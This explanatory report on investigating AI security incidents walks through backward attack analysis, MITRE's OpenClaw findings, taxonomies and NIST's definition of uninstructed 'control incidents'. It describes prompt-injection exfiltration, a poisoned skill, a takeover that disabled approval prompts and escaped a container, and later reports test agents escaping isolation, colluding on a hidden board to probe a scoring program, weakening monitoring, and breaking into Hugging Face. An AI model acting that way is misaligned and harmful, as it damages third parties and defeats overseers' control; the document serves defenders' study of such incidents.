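1. *Fix the observed harm.* The mail server has a copy of the message, with the time and the outside address. "Somebody hacked the assistant" is a conclusion, and it is too early for one.
2. *Reconstruct the preceding events.* Before the email came the tool call that sent it, and before that the search that found the medical report. Earlier still, the assistant read a letter from an unrelated claimant, which contained a hidden instruction.
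3. *Label each event with a technique.* In ATLAS, sending the report is "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool", and the letter's instruction is indirect prompt injection.
4. *Mark the inferences.* The logs show that the model received the letter. They do not show that the letter caused the email, although that is the likeliest explanation.
5. *Find where the chain could have broken.* The team looks for the earliest point at which it could have acted, and for points that several routes of attack share.
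6. *Choose the measures.* If the assistant could write only to the claimant whose file was open, this email would have failed whatever the letter contained.

The search also has to go forward. *Defensive Posture*, a guide for defenders from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, advises tracing back from the first clue to the initial compromise and then following what the attacker did next. The insurer should therefore check whether the same letter set off any other emails.

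In *Purple Teaming with Attack Flow*, Tan recommends concentrating on the start of an attack and on its chokepoints, the steps that several paths share, instead of defending against every technique. These two priorities can conflict. The insurer's earliest opportunity to intervene was when the letter arrived, but it can't stop accepting letters from claimants, and a filter would miss some hidden instructions. In this case, a firm rule is better placed on the shared step near the end, sending the email.

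### Facts, inferences and gaps

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Cyber Threat Intelligence* explains how to build a flow from published reports. Analysts put the events in order, match each one to a technique and set a confidence level for anything doubtful. They should prefer first-hand technical analyses that separate facts from assumptions, and avoid news stories and articles that mainly promote a product.

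The guide's worked example is a campaign by the hacking group MuddyWater against Turkish users, and it has two gaps. The attackers' code contacted a "canary token", a web address that alerts its owner when someone opens it. ATT&CK had no technique for this, so the Center gave the action a plain name. The investigators also never obtained the final piece of malware, so nobody knew what the attackers wanted. Any single answer would have been a guess, so the Center's diagram ends in three possible goals (espionage, theft of intellectual property and ransomware), based on the group's earlier campaigns.

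Readers can easily mistake an inference for a recorded event, even in training material. *Defensive Posture* includes four sample log entries from a Windows computer, in which someone searches for documents, deletes files 75 seconds later, creates a new account about an hour after that, and steals passwords the next day. The Center suggests that the timing may point to an attacker gathering data, sending it out and cleaning up, but none of the entries shows data leaving.

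The Center also concludes that PowerShell led to three of the four actions and deserves priority. But the entry for the new account does not show which program created it, so a team that followed the diagram would spend money partly because of a link nobody had observed. The entry does show that an administrator's account created the new account a day before the password theft. The attacker may already have controlled the administrator's account, and an investigator working backward should ask how the attacker gained that control.

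Software can speed up the drawing. Attack Flow can now draft a sequence from a PDF, a web page or plain text, and a machine learning model called the Technique Inference Engine suggests techniques that often occur together. Cunningham and Robbins tell analysts to check the result against the source material. This check is essential because a suggestion is based on what other attackers usually did and is not evidence of what this one did. The engine's techniques and Attack Flow's recommended mitigations both come from ATT&CK, so a team will probably have to do more of the work itself for the steps specific to AI.

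### MITRE's OpenClaw investigation

MITRE published an example of backward analysis on 9 February 2026. Whereas OpenClaw's own threat model tries to anticipate attacks on the agent, MITRE started with four that people had already reported:

- *Exposed control interfaces (25 January).* A security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the public internet. The configuration file gave the researcher credentials for connected services. Prompts through the chat window then led to full control of the agent's container, the isolated environment in which it ran.
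- *A poisoned skill (26 January).* Researchers published an add-on with a malicious prompt hidden inside it, which could run code on the user's computer. They also exploited flaws in the marketplace's programming interface to make the skill look trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. Because of those flaws, the figure is a poor guide to how many people installed it.
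- *A one-click takeover (1 February).* A researcher showed that a victim who clicked a malicious link could lose control of the whole computer within milliseconds.
- *Command and control (3 February).* Researchers at the company HiddenLayer showed that hidden instructions on a web page could make OpenClaw run a script. The script added lasting instructions to the agent's future system prompts, so an attacker could keep sending it commands.

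All four of these "critical incidents", as MITRE calls them, were researchers' findings or demonstrations. PromptRiskDB labels the first and last as exercises in its copies of the ATLAS records (PromptRiskDB's *Exposed ClawdBot Control Interfaces Leads to Credential Access and Execution* and *OpenClaw Command & Control via Prompt Injection*). MITRE describes the poisoned skill as a proof of concept. The exposed control panels were real installations that a criminal could have found just as easily, but MITRE does not report that one did.

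MITRE's analysts mapped each case to ATLAS and combined the paths into one attack graph. The recurring techniques were direct and indirect prompt injection, use of the agent's tools, and changes to its configuration. In MITRE's announcement, *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, Sundar (2026) describes the results as chokepoints "that adversaries rely on".

Four demonstrations can't show which techniques real attackers are most likely to use, because researchers look for attacks that are new and worth publishing, while a criminal may need only a stolen password. MITRE also treats a technique's maturity as a proxy for its likelihood, although the maturity label records only what kind of evidence exists. The graph is better evidence about OpenClaw's design. Attacks that started from a link and from a web page both ended by changing how the agent would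 behave later, so its settings and standing instructions need protection wherever an attack starts.

MITRE also says it discovered seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw", but doesn't mark which seven. It then says that all the techniques had been demonstrated or realized elsewhere, which is hard to reconcile with calling seven of them unique. Some of the techniques it lists were certainly older, such as the September 2025 entries on an agent's memory and configuration. MITRE may mean seven entries that it added because of the investigation, but readers can't check the number.

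### MITRE's table of mitigations

MITRE's table matches 14 techniques with measures. In the version below, "guardrails" are checks on a model's inputs and outputs. "Tool restrictions" prevent untrusted material that an agent reads from triggering its tools. "Agent permissions" combines the ATLAS entries for agents with special privileges and for agents that serve a single user.

| Tactic | Technique | Mitigations |
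|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Prompt Smuggling via Public-Facing Application | Guardrails; tool restrictions |
| Initial access | Drive-by Compromise | Guardrails; tool restrictions; agent permissions |
| Initial access | AI Supply Chain Compromise: AI Software | Tool permissions |
| Initial access | AI Supply Chain Compromise: Model | Access controls on stored models and data |
| Execution | User Execution: Malicious Link | Still Under Investigation |
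| Execution | LLM Prompt Injection | Guardrails; tool restrictions |
| Persistence | AI Agent Context Poisoning | Guardrails; logging; memory hardening; separation of components; agent permissions |
| Privilege escalation | Escape to Host | Still Under Investigation |
| Defence evasion | Modify AI Agent Configuration | Still Under Investigation |
| Credential access | AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting; Credentials from AI Agent Configuration | Tool permissions; agent permissions |
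| Collection | Data from AI Services | Human approval |
| Exfiltration | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool | Human approval; guardrails; tool restrictions |
| Impact | Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Tool permissions; guardrails; tool restrictions; human approval |

Beside the techniques, MITRE lists the weaknesses that made them possible, and the same few appear in many rows. OpenClaw stored web pages, users' commands and the output of skills in the same memory without recording how far to trust each. A single agent read untrusted text and carried out powerful actions, and it could delete files, use credentials or send data out without anyone's approval. An engineer might learn more from this column than from the technique names, because changing the memory or the approval rules would affect several attacks at once.

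Mitigations are scarcest for the three recurring techniques, where the attack graph suggests they matter most. Only prompt injection comes with any advice. Use of the agent's tools has no row of its own, and the row for changing the configuration lists no measure.

### The one-click takeover in reverse

The one-click takeover involves all three of the techniques that MITRE marks "Still Under Investigation". PromptRiskDB's *OpenClaw 1-Click Remote Code Execution*, another copy of an ATLAS record labelled "exercise", divides the case into nine steps. In reverse order they are:

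| Steps back | Event | Tactic or technique |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The attacker can run commands on the victim's computer | Execution (the harm) |
| 1 | The agent's commands run outside its container | Escape to Host |
| 2 | The agent no longer asks the user to approve dangerous commands | Modify AI Agent Configuration |
| 3 | The attacker uses a stolen access token | Privilege escalation |
| 4 | The attacker gets around a restriction on outside connections | Defence evasion |
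| 5 | The attacker steals the token | Credential access |
| 6 | The victim clicks a link | User Execution: Malicious Link |
| 7 and 8 | The attacker prepares the attack | Resource development |

The researcher carried out every step, so this account needs no inferences. For a real victim, the first clue might be an unfamiliar program on the computer. The changed settings would be obvious to anyone who looked, but the attacker's use of the token could resemble the owner's own login. The only trace of the link might be in the browser's history. The team would probably have to mark the theft of the token as an inference.

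Working backward also helps a team choose measures. MITRE's table lists human approval several times, but in this incident the attacker switched it off two steps before the harm. The whole attack took milliseconds, too fast for anyone to intervene after the click, so any measure that could stop it had to be in place already.

The victim could have stopped the attack first by not clicking the link, but that is poor protection because people click links all day. A better opportunity came one step later, when OpenClaw's control panel accepted a connection address from the link without checking it and sent the token there. CyberInsider's *Critical 1-Click RCE Bug in OpenClaw Enables Full System Takeover* reports that Mav Levin of the security company depthfirst found the flaw and chained it with another. Levin explains in depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)*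 that the stolen token alone could not get past the sandbox or reach installations running on a user's own machine, so several barriers had to fail.

OpenClaw's developers had already patched the flaw, CVE-2026-25253, when MITRE published its table. According to the security site uinat.pages.dev, the fix, version 2026.1.29, came out on 30 January, ten days before the investigation was published. The right defence for an ordinary user was to install this update, which was available despite the label "Still Under Investigation".

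A patch fixes one flaw, while a mitigation in ATLAS is meant to work against a technique however an attacker carries it out. Fixing how the control panel handles links leaves open whether a single token should be enough to switch off both the approval prompts and the container. An attacker who obtained a valid token another way might be able to make the same changes. Requiring a separate confirmation on the computer itself would address that risk but would be less convenient.

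It is unclear whether MITRE has since filled the three gaps. Cunningham and Dotter do not connect these techniques to any of the mitigations that the Secure AI project had added by April 2026. PromptRiskDB's record of the takeover has the note "No connected defenses found", but this depends on how the website links its records and does not prove that ATLAS has no relevant mitigations. In the meantime, a team can consult ATT&CK's own entry for malicious links (T1204.001).

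### How labelling errors affect the choice of controls

An analyst who knew only that someone had changed an AI agent's behaviour might label the takeover "prompt injection". MITRE's table would then lead the team to guardrails and tool restrictions. Neither would have stopped the attack, because the attacker changed the settings through OpenClaw's gateway and didn't need the model to follow malicious instructions.

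*Beyond Single Reports* (Haque, Hamer and colleagues, 2026) measured how such mistakes affect the choice of controls. The study tested automated methods for finding ATT&CK techniques in published reports about three campaigns named after the software involved, SolarWinds, XZ Utils and Log4j. It excluded reports that already gave ATT&CK identifiers, because those would have made the task too easy. The remaining 90 reports covered 82 techniques.

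Of the 29 methods, six used rules to look for relevant phrases, fifteen were classifiers that sorted sentences by technique, and eight used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model. Haque and colleagues pooled each method's results for all the reports on a campaign, because one report may describe the attackers' aims and another their malware.

Each method received an F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that are right with the share of the true techniques it finds. The best score was 78.6% for SolarWinds and 54.9% for XZ Utils. The language model methods did about 26% better on pooled reports than in earlier tests on single reports, while the classifiers did 30% worse. But the earlier tests used different reports, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pooling.

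To see how the errors would affect a defender, Haque and colleagues linked the techniques to controls in P-SSCRM, a framework of 73 measures for protecting the software supply chain. A missed technique can lead to a *missed control*, which the organisation needs but does not learn about. A wrongly added technique can lead to an *unnecessary control*, which costs money without addressing anything in the attack. The table shows the errors of one fine-tuned method that they examined in detail.

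| Campaign | Reports | Techniques wrongly added | Techniques missed | Controls missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | 21 | 15 | 10 | 14 of 35 |
| XZ Utils | 28 | 26 | 15 | 23 of 32 |
| Log4j | 41 | 24 | 6 | 8 of 38 |

In each campaign the method missed more controls than techniques, because one technique can call for several controls. When the method misses a technique, the team will still find any of its controls that another technique in the same attack calls for, but will leave the rest out of the plan. A wrong label can also lead to the right control by accident.

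The method that was most consistent on controls gave the language model descriptions of the five ATT&CK techniques closest to the text. It missed eight of the necessary controls for SolarWinds, eight for XZ Utils and eleven for Log4j. The rule-based methods added no false techniques, but the best of them missed 33 of the 38 controls for Log4j. A team that judged such a tool only by how rarely it added false techniques would overrate it. All 29 methods missed certain controls in every campaign, including intrusion monitoring and supplier management.

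Haque and colleagues conclude that missing about 10% of techniques leaves a gap of about 23% in controls. The 23% comes from SolarWinds, but they report elsewhere that the language model methods found only about 75% of the SolarWinds techniques before further reports stopped helping much. On those figures, the methods missed about 25% of the techniques, so the two gaps would be about equal. The evidence that errors in identifying techniques carry over into the controls is solid, but the claim that the gap more than doubles is weaker.

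The effect of unnecessary controls is harder to judge because the published table counts only missed controls. Haque and colleagues define coverage so that unnecessary controls lower the score, but the percentages they report match the share of necessary controls that a method found. By that measure, a tool that recommended every control in the framework would score 100%.

Some mistakes came from similar definitions. For instance, "Develop Capabilities" and "Obtain Capabilities" both describe an attacker preparing tools. But similar definitions accounted for at most a third of the wrong labels in any campaign, so clearer definitions would not fix most of them. The answer key also depended on judgement, since two of the researchers disagreed about 26 of the links between techniques and controls, and a third researcher had to decide.

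The study covers conventional attacks and ATT&CK, so it gives no error rate for ATLAS. A larger model might also do better. Most methods stopped improving after 5 to 15 reports, and the long, technical reports helped most. The insurer will not have 15 outside reports on its own incident, so it should have a second person check each label before anyone buys a control because of it, starting with the labels that are the only reason for a purchase.

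### What evidence an AI incident needs

The insurer can label events only if it has records of them. In May 2026 NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and other organisations. It published the results as NIST Internal Report 8621, *NIST Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). According to ExecutiveGov, participants warned that the usual monitoring of networks, computers and logins may not capture prompt injection, changes in a model's behaviour or unauthorised actions by an agent.

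They also stressed the need for detailed records of models, data sources, agents, identities and outside suppliers. For the insurer's stray email, the team would want the following:

| Evidence | Question it helps to answer | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Is the team testing the same model that sent the email? | The insurer and the model's supplier |
| Prompts and outputs | What did the employee ask, and what did the assistant write? | The insurer or the supplier |
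| Retrieved data and memory | Did the model receive the hostile letter? | The insurer |
| Tool calls and results | Which files did the assistant open, and what did it send? | Whoever runs the agent software |
| Identities and permissions | Which account did the assistant use, and what could that account do? | The insurer's login service |
| Suppliers' records | Did a model, package or online service change beforehand? | Model hubs, package indexes and cloud companies |

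A conventional investigation would probably recover the email and the login, but it could easily miss the letter that caused the event. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) similarly notes in its incident response guidance that existing detection methods do not adequately handle decisions whose reasons nobody can observe.

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive at the security company Mitiga, recommends treating an agent's account of itself, such as the assistant's explanation of why it sent the email, as a claim and not as evidence. It also recommends keeping records where the agent cannot reach them, since agents have weakened their own monitoring before. When a supplier hosts the agent, the supplier may hold the record of its steps, but the company still has the logs from its own login, cloud and data systems.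 Mitiga has a commercial interest in the subject, but the advice is sound because the mail server's record of what the assistant sent does not depend on the assistant's account.

A model's maker, a reseller and a cloud company may each hold part of the evidence, and none of them has to hand it over unless a law or contract requires it. Participants in NIST's workshop therefore called for contracts that cover incident notification, audit rights and evidence preservation. The insurer has to negotiate those terms when it buys the service, because after an incident it will have much less bargaining power and the supplier may already have deleted the logs.

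Keeping everything creates another risk. MeriTalk reports that participants saw a conflict between preserving records (prompts, outputs and tool use) and protecting the sensitive information in them. A full log of the claims assistant would be a second store of customers' medical details, and an attractive target. The insurer could limit who may read the log and how long it keeps each part. But if it deletes the letters after a week, it won't be able to investigate a leak that a customer reports after a month.

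A similar tension arises in the first hours. Isolating one computer may not stop an agent that can act through several connected services, so the workshop's participants discussed revoking its credentials. The insurer would want to revoke them at once, but it should copy the assistant's memory and settings before anyone reinstalls the assistant. US agencies' voluntary practices for training and evaluating advanced agents, published in October 2026, include preserving model weights and environments as far as an investigation needs them, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

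### Why a rerun may not reproduce the incident

In conventional software, an investigator can often repeat the input, see the same fault, fix the code and confirm that the fault is gone. Microsoft explains in its guidance on AI incidents that this approach fails for AI systems because a prompt that produces harmful output today may produce something different tomorrow. Language models usually choose each word partly at random. The supplier may also have updated the model, someone may have edited a document that the assistant retrieved, or the assistant's memory may contain new entries.

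A failed rerun is therefore weak evidence. Suppose the hidden instruction in the letter works one time in twenty. If the insurer repeats the conversation 20 times under identical conditions, there is about a 36% chance (0.95^20) that the instruction never works. The team would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. For the same reason, 20 clean runs after a fix could easily be luck.

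A successful rerun shows that the letter can make the assistant leak a file, which is good reason to act. But another document might have contained a similar instruction on the day of the leak, so only records from that time can establish whether the letter caused it. If those records are missing, the flow diagram should continue to mark the link between the letter and the leak as an inference.

The insurer is more likely to reproduce the leak if it saves the exact version of the model, its settings, the retrieved text and the results that each tool returned. It can then replay the incident in an isolated copy of the system, with outgoing email switched off. The output may still vary, so the team should report how many attempts it made and how many of them produced the leak.

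NIST concludes that incident response designed for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply it to AI. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) notes that NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its main guidance on incident response, which it last revised in 2025. One part of the update would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. NIST may also extend SP 800-92, its guidance on logs, to cover events in a model's lifecycle and forensic evidence. These plans are based on workshop discussions, not on tests of which records investigators need. MeriTalk reports that the plans have no deadlines, so for now the insurer will have to decide for itself what to log.

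## Can every incident be placed in a taxonomy?

With good logs, the insurer can see what its assistant did, but it still has to find a category for the event. In *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, Huwyler (2025) reports sorting 133 incidents into nine domains with none left over, a classification coverage of 100%. The incidents came from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI systems that failed or caused harm.

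| Domain | What it covers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Harmful or unintended uses of AI, from prompt injection to deepfakes | 81 (61%) |
| Unreliable outputs | False or illogical answers that nobody outside provoked | 36 (27%) |
| Supply chain | Attacks through outside models, data or software | 7 (5%) |
| Poisoning, privacy, adversarial inputs, biases, drift and theft of intellectual property | Six separate domains | 9 in total (7%) |

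Huwyler gives the first three counts, and the nine in the last row are what remains.

### Why broad domains are easy to fill

A taxonomy with a single category called "AI problems" would also cover 100% of incidents. Nine domains are more informative than one, but "misuse" is still very broad. It includes prompt injection, jailbreaks, disinformation and "shadow AI", which is staff using AI tools that their employer has not approved. It covers both a criminal who clones a voice to cheat a pensioner and a claimant who hides an instruction in a letter to an insurer. In the voice fraud, nobody has compromised the AI tool, which does what its user asks. Of the two incidents, the insurer's engineers could do something only about the letter.

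Huwyler lists 53 sub-threats under the domains but gives no incident counts for them, so readers can't tell how many of the 81 misuse cases were attacks on an AI system. Sorting the incidents by sub-threat would have been a harder test, because a deepfake and an injected instruction would need separate entries.

Broad domains suit Huwyler's purpose, which is to estimate financial losses. He wants companies to feed the frequency and cost of incidents in each domain into a simulation and use the result to decide how much money to set aside. A finance director may not need to know which kind of prompt injection caused a loss.

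The paper also contradicts itself about the sample. The methods section gives the period as 2019 to 2025, but according to the results section, the database received the reports between 30 May and 17 November 2025. The methods section lists unreliable outputs and biases as the most common failures, but in the results section misuse is by far the most common, and there is an explanation for why so few cases involved bias. The two sections may describe different versions of the analysis, and a coverage figure is hard to judge without knowing which incidents it refers to.

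The test was also not fully independent, because Huwyler had already used the same database to help rank the sub-threats. Even with a perfect sample, 133 successes in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of about 2%, because 0.978^133 is roughly 0.05. The real uncertainty is larger because incidents that companies keep to themselves never reach the database, which Huwyler accepts when he discusses bias and drift.

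### What two studies found missing from ATLAS

ATLAS is much more detailed than Huwyler's nine domains, so an incident has more chances to fall between its entries. Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, looked for attacks that ATLAS had missed. They assembled 93 threats from three sources:

- *ATLAS itself* supplied 26 attack scenarios from 2016 to 2024, all that it contained at the time.
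- *The AI Incident Database* supplied 12. The researchers searched it for words such as "attack", which returned 254 records. Only 18 involved tactics or techniques named in ATLAS or its parent, ATT&CK, and 12 remained once the researchers had removed duplicates.
- *Academic papers* supplied 55. A system built on the language model GPT-4o extracted attack methods from 300 papers, which the researchers had drawn at random from 4,820.

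None of the 12 incidents appeared among the ATLAS case studies. This is a gap in MITRE's collection of examples, not evidence of missing categories. Foundjem and colleagues kept an incident only if ATLAS or ATT&CK already had a name for something in it, so all 12 could be labeled.

Dividing 18 by 254 gives 7%, but this is also not the share of attacks that the two frameworks cover. A search for "attack" can return a story about a physical assault or an online smear campaign, and neither need involve a compromised AI system.

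A label can also fit badly. The study's worked example is a 2022 record about Tek Fog, an app said to manipulate social media trends and take over inactive WhatsApp accounts in India. Foundjem and colleagues give it four technique labels, including one for creating a "proxy" model from an existing one. A proxy is normally a stand-in for the model under attack, on which the attacker can practise, but Tek Fog's reported targets were people. The label also depends on a guess, since Foundjem and colleagues say only that the app "may" use a model such as GPT-2. The incident still counts as classified, although an engineer would learn little from the classification.

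The methods taken from papers look more like real gaps in the taxonomy. Foundjem and colleagues say that ATLAS did not cover the theft of commercial language models through their public interfaces, the leakage of memorised training data, or a new kind of jailbreak. In that jailbreak, the attacker asks a model to compare versions of a prompt and uses its preferences to improve the attack step by step.

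However, when Kiribuchi and colleagues compared ATLAS with their own list in June 2025, they found ATLAS entries for model extraction, data leakage from language models and jailbreaks. An analyst could file all three methods under those entries, so they look like new procedures for existing techniques rather than techniques that ATLAS lacks.

Kiribuchi and colleagues name five attacks that they could not find in ATLAS:

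- *Attribute inference*: deducing a hidden fact about a person in the training data, such as an illness.
- *Property inference*: learning something about the training data as a whole, such as the proportion of fraudulent claims.
- *Prompt stealing*: working out the prompt that produced a given output.
- *Adversarial fine-tuning*: giving a model further training to remove its safety behaviour.
- *Rowhammer*: accessing parts of a memory chip so rapidly that nearby bits flip, which can corrupt a model's parameters.

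Even this list depends on how exact a match the reader requires. In their table, Kiribuchi and colleagues put all attacks that extract information about training data under one ATLAS technique, exfiltration through a model's interface. These attacks include attribute and property inference, so an analyst could classify both under the parent technique and lose only detail. The other three have no such parent in the table, so they are stronger evidence of a gap.

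Later releases of ATLAS may have closed some of these gaps. The May 2026 release has about twice as many techniques as the version Foundjem and colleagues used, which had 52. But the new techniques that MITRE and its partners have publicised since September 2025 mostly concern agents, and none is one of the five. Nobody appears to have repeated either comparison with a 2026 release, so an analyst who meets one of these attacks should search the current matrix before concluding that it has no entry.

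### One incident, two labels

Coverage figures also don't show the opposite problem, an incident that fits in two places. Suppose the insurer finds that its assistant recommends paying any claim that mentions a certain clinic. The engineers trace the behaviour to the model they downloaded, which somebody had tampered with before it reached them.

Huwyler's taxonomy lists "Tainted Open-Source Models" under poisoning and "Compromised Pre-trained Model" under supply chain. Both categories describe an incident involving a compromised open-source pre-trained model, but they point engineers towards different measures.

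| Label | What it draws attention to | Likely measure | What the measure would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | What the model learned | Test the model for triggers, then retrain or replace it | A replacement that someone tampers with on its way to the insurer |
| Supply chain | How the model arrived | Accept models only from approved publishers and check each file's hash | A model that an approved publisher trained on poisoned data |

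The insurer probably needs both measures. But if its incident form has room for only one label, whoever fills it in may decide which measure the company pays for. The choice also affects the insurer's loss estimates, because Huwyler treats poisoning as a rare, high-cost event. His sample has only seven supply chain incidents, so classifying three of them differently would nearly halve that domain, while coverage would remain 100%.

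More specific labels are more useful but harder to justify. Labeling an incident "supply chain" requires evidence only that the problem came from outside the organization, while "compromised pre-trained model" requires evidence that the fault was in the model rather than in a software package. To show that someone altered the model file after its publisher released it, an analyst would need the publisher's original for comparison. Analysts should classify each incident only as specifically as the evidence allows. A coverage figure should therefore state the level of classification used, because placing every incident in a broad domain is much easier than placing every incident in a sub-technique.

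An analyst using ATLAS can label the tampering and the download separately, but an incident with five labels may then be counted in five totals.

### Do two people choose the same label?

If two careful analysts often disagree, a taxonomy can cover every incident and still produce unreliable statistics. The usual test is to have them label the same incidents separately. Raw agreement can be misleading when one category dominates, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

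kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who assigned labels at random, in the proportions Huwyler found, would agree on about 45% of incidents (roughly 0.61² + 0.27² + 0.05²), mostly because both would so often choose "misuse". If two real analysts agreed on 80%, their kappa would be (0.80 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45), or about 0.64. Huwyler does not report that a second person classified any of the incidents, so his paper gives neither percent agreement nor kappa.

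There also seems to be no published measure of how closely people agree when they classify incidents with ATLAS, Cisco's framework, NIST's taxonomy or OWASP's lists. The nearest evidence concerns software flaws. Wang and colleagues' labellers agreed closely only after refining their definitions. Foundjem and colleagues report agreement (kappa) of 0.93 between two security professionals who checked labels for the lifecycle phase, software layer and infrastructure that each vulnerability affects.

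People would probably agree less about incidents than that 0.93 suggests. The professionals were double-checking labels, and it is easier to accept a plausible label than to choose one from a long list. In addition, a vulnerability report identifies the faulty software, whereas an incident record may be a newspaper article that leaves out how the attack worked.

Software can apply labels consistently without applying them correctly. Foundjem and colleagues had one model sort software flaws into eight types of threat, then had GPT-4o review the first model's low-confidence labels. On 200 flaws labelled by hand, the F1 score (the combined measure of accuracy also used for the ATT&CK labelling tools) rose from 0.71 to 0.87. According to a footnote in the paper, the researchers also used these 200 flaws to tune the system, which would inflate the result.

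CVE-2024-3099 shows why somebody still has to read the underlying report. The flaw affects MLflow, a tool for managing models, and lets two models share a name. The model that first classified the flaw labeled it model extraction. GPT-4o changed the label to poisoning of a model repository, which is reasonable because a user could then load the wrong model. But elsewhere the same paper describes CVE-2024-3099 as a flaw in handling web requests, and later as an attack that swaps synonyms to get past a filter. GPT-4o's recorded reasoning also cites an ATLAS entry numbered "IMP-T1645", although ATLAS technique numbers begin with "AML". An analyst who trusted the identifier and the score could copy any of these errors into a company's incident records.

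### Incidents without an attacker

At least 36 of Huwyler's 133 incidents involved no attacker. They were unreliable outputs, which he defines as errors without outside manipulation. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, made a similar distinction in its analysis of 169 AI incidents in 2021. It listed backdoors and data poisoning as intentional, and discrimination, user error and "unauthorized decisions" as unintentional.

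ATLAS is a list of attacks, so it has no suitable place for unintentional failures. Huwyler criticises this omission and says that such failures can carry greater operational risks than attacks. But the omission is a problem only if someone claims that ATLAS can be used to classify any AI incident.

Agents make the boundary less clear, because an agent can break into a computer without any person telling it to. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave such events a name, the "SI control incident". According to National Law Review, an event qualifies if it meets these conditions:

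- One or more agents took a significant action.
- The action was "uninstructed", meaning that neither the operator nor any adversary directed it.
- The action compromised a policy, control or security measure, which may be explicit or implicit.
- The operator had imposed that limit to define the agent's task or to keep people in charge.

The agencies also define a "near-miss", an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

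The second condition excludes actions caused by prompt injection or a deliberately planted backdoor. An agent that obeys a hidden instruction in a letter is doing what an adversary told it to do, and so is an agent with a backdoor, except that the adversary gave the instruction earlier by altering the model. In both cases, defenders can look for an attacker and close the way in, as they already do in ordinary cybersecurity. The agencies distinguish a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target, from a control incident, in which the AI system is the source of the problem. An event can be both if an agent breaks into somebody else's system.

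The agencies also give examples of harm that need not involve hacking, such as an agent moving physical equipment without permission, contacting outsiders or making an unauthorised payment.

How to classify the leak of the insurer's medical report depends on why the assistant sent it. If the hidden instruction in the letter made the assistant send the email, the leak was a cybersecurity incident. If the letter was harmless and the assistant sent the report because a quick reply seemed likely to settle the claim, it was a control incident. The mail server would hold the same record in both cases, so that record alone can't determine the category.

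To establish that an action was uninstructed, an investigator has to rule out every adversary by finding no hostile text in anything the assistant read and no backdoor in the model. The usual tests can miss a backdoor, so the first label should be provisional, and "cause unknown" should be an acceptable entry.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-known case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, an attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out.

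The agents were supposed to be isolated, but SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* explains that they got out through a previously unknown flaw in a package-registry proxy, a server that passes software requests to an outside index. They then reached Hugging Face's production systems. The campaign affected four accounts on four outside services. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 of the agents' actions.

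METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were also meant to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to learn how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

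This incident meets the agencies' definition. A break-in at another company is significant, and the agents escaped the isolation that set the limits of the test. OpenAI asked them to solve hacking problems but did not direct them to attack Hugging Face, and neither report points to an outside adversary.

Other events from the same summer are harder to classify. SC Media describes tests run with an outside company, Irregular, in which the test environment had internet access by mistake. The table applies the definition to these events, but the agencies have not ruled on any of these cases.

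| Event | Who directed the action? | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break out of a test and into Hugging Face | Nobody | Yes |
| A model attacks a real website because its fictional target had the same name | The operator, who named the target | Probably not |
| An Anthropic model publishes a malicious package to solve a hacking exercise, and real computers install it | The operator set the exercise but not this step | Arguable |
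| A hidden instruction makes the insurer's assistant email a medical report | An attacker | No |

In the second case, the model believed it was still inside the exercise and did roughly what its operator had asked. The fault was in the environment. The third is less clear because the model chose to publish the package, but TechRadar reports that it too had been told it was in an offline simulation. A narrow reading of "uninstructed" would exclude this case, while one that gave more weight to the operator's implicit limits would include it.

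Calculating what share of incidents a taxonomy covers requires deciding what counts as one incident, which is open to argument. Irregular said that its customers' public disclosures all came from one problem in one test scenario, so they could count as one incident or several. The TechRadar article, written by a Mitiga executive, puts the number of disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October at roughly 30. The executive's own tally of documented cases is over 80.

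### The agencies' ten practices

The definition comes with ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. National Law Review and The Vanguard USA describe the practices in five stages.

| Stage | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Staff and organisational readiness | Give agents single-use machines and a short list of permitted connections; hold drills; start a run only if senior leaders accept the risk |
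| Detect | 3. Monitoring; 4. Checks on the monitors | Place "canaries" that raise an alarm if an agent goes out of bounds; attack the monitors to find their weaknesses |
| Respond | 5. Evidence; 6. Shutdown | Keep tamper-resistant logs, including the actions that controls blocked; pause similar agents; revoke credentials |
| Recover | 7. Proof of containment before restarting | Replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it |
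| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public | Give victims a timeline and transcripts; report near-misses as well as incidents |

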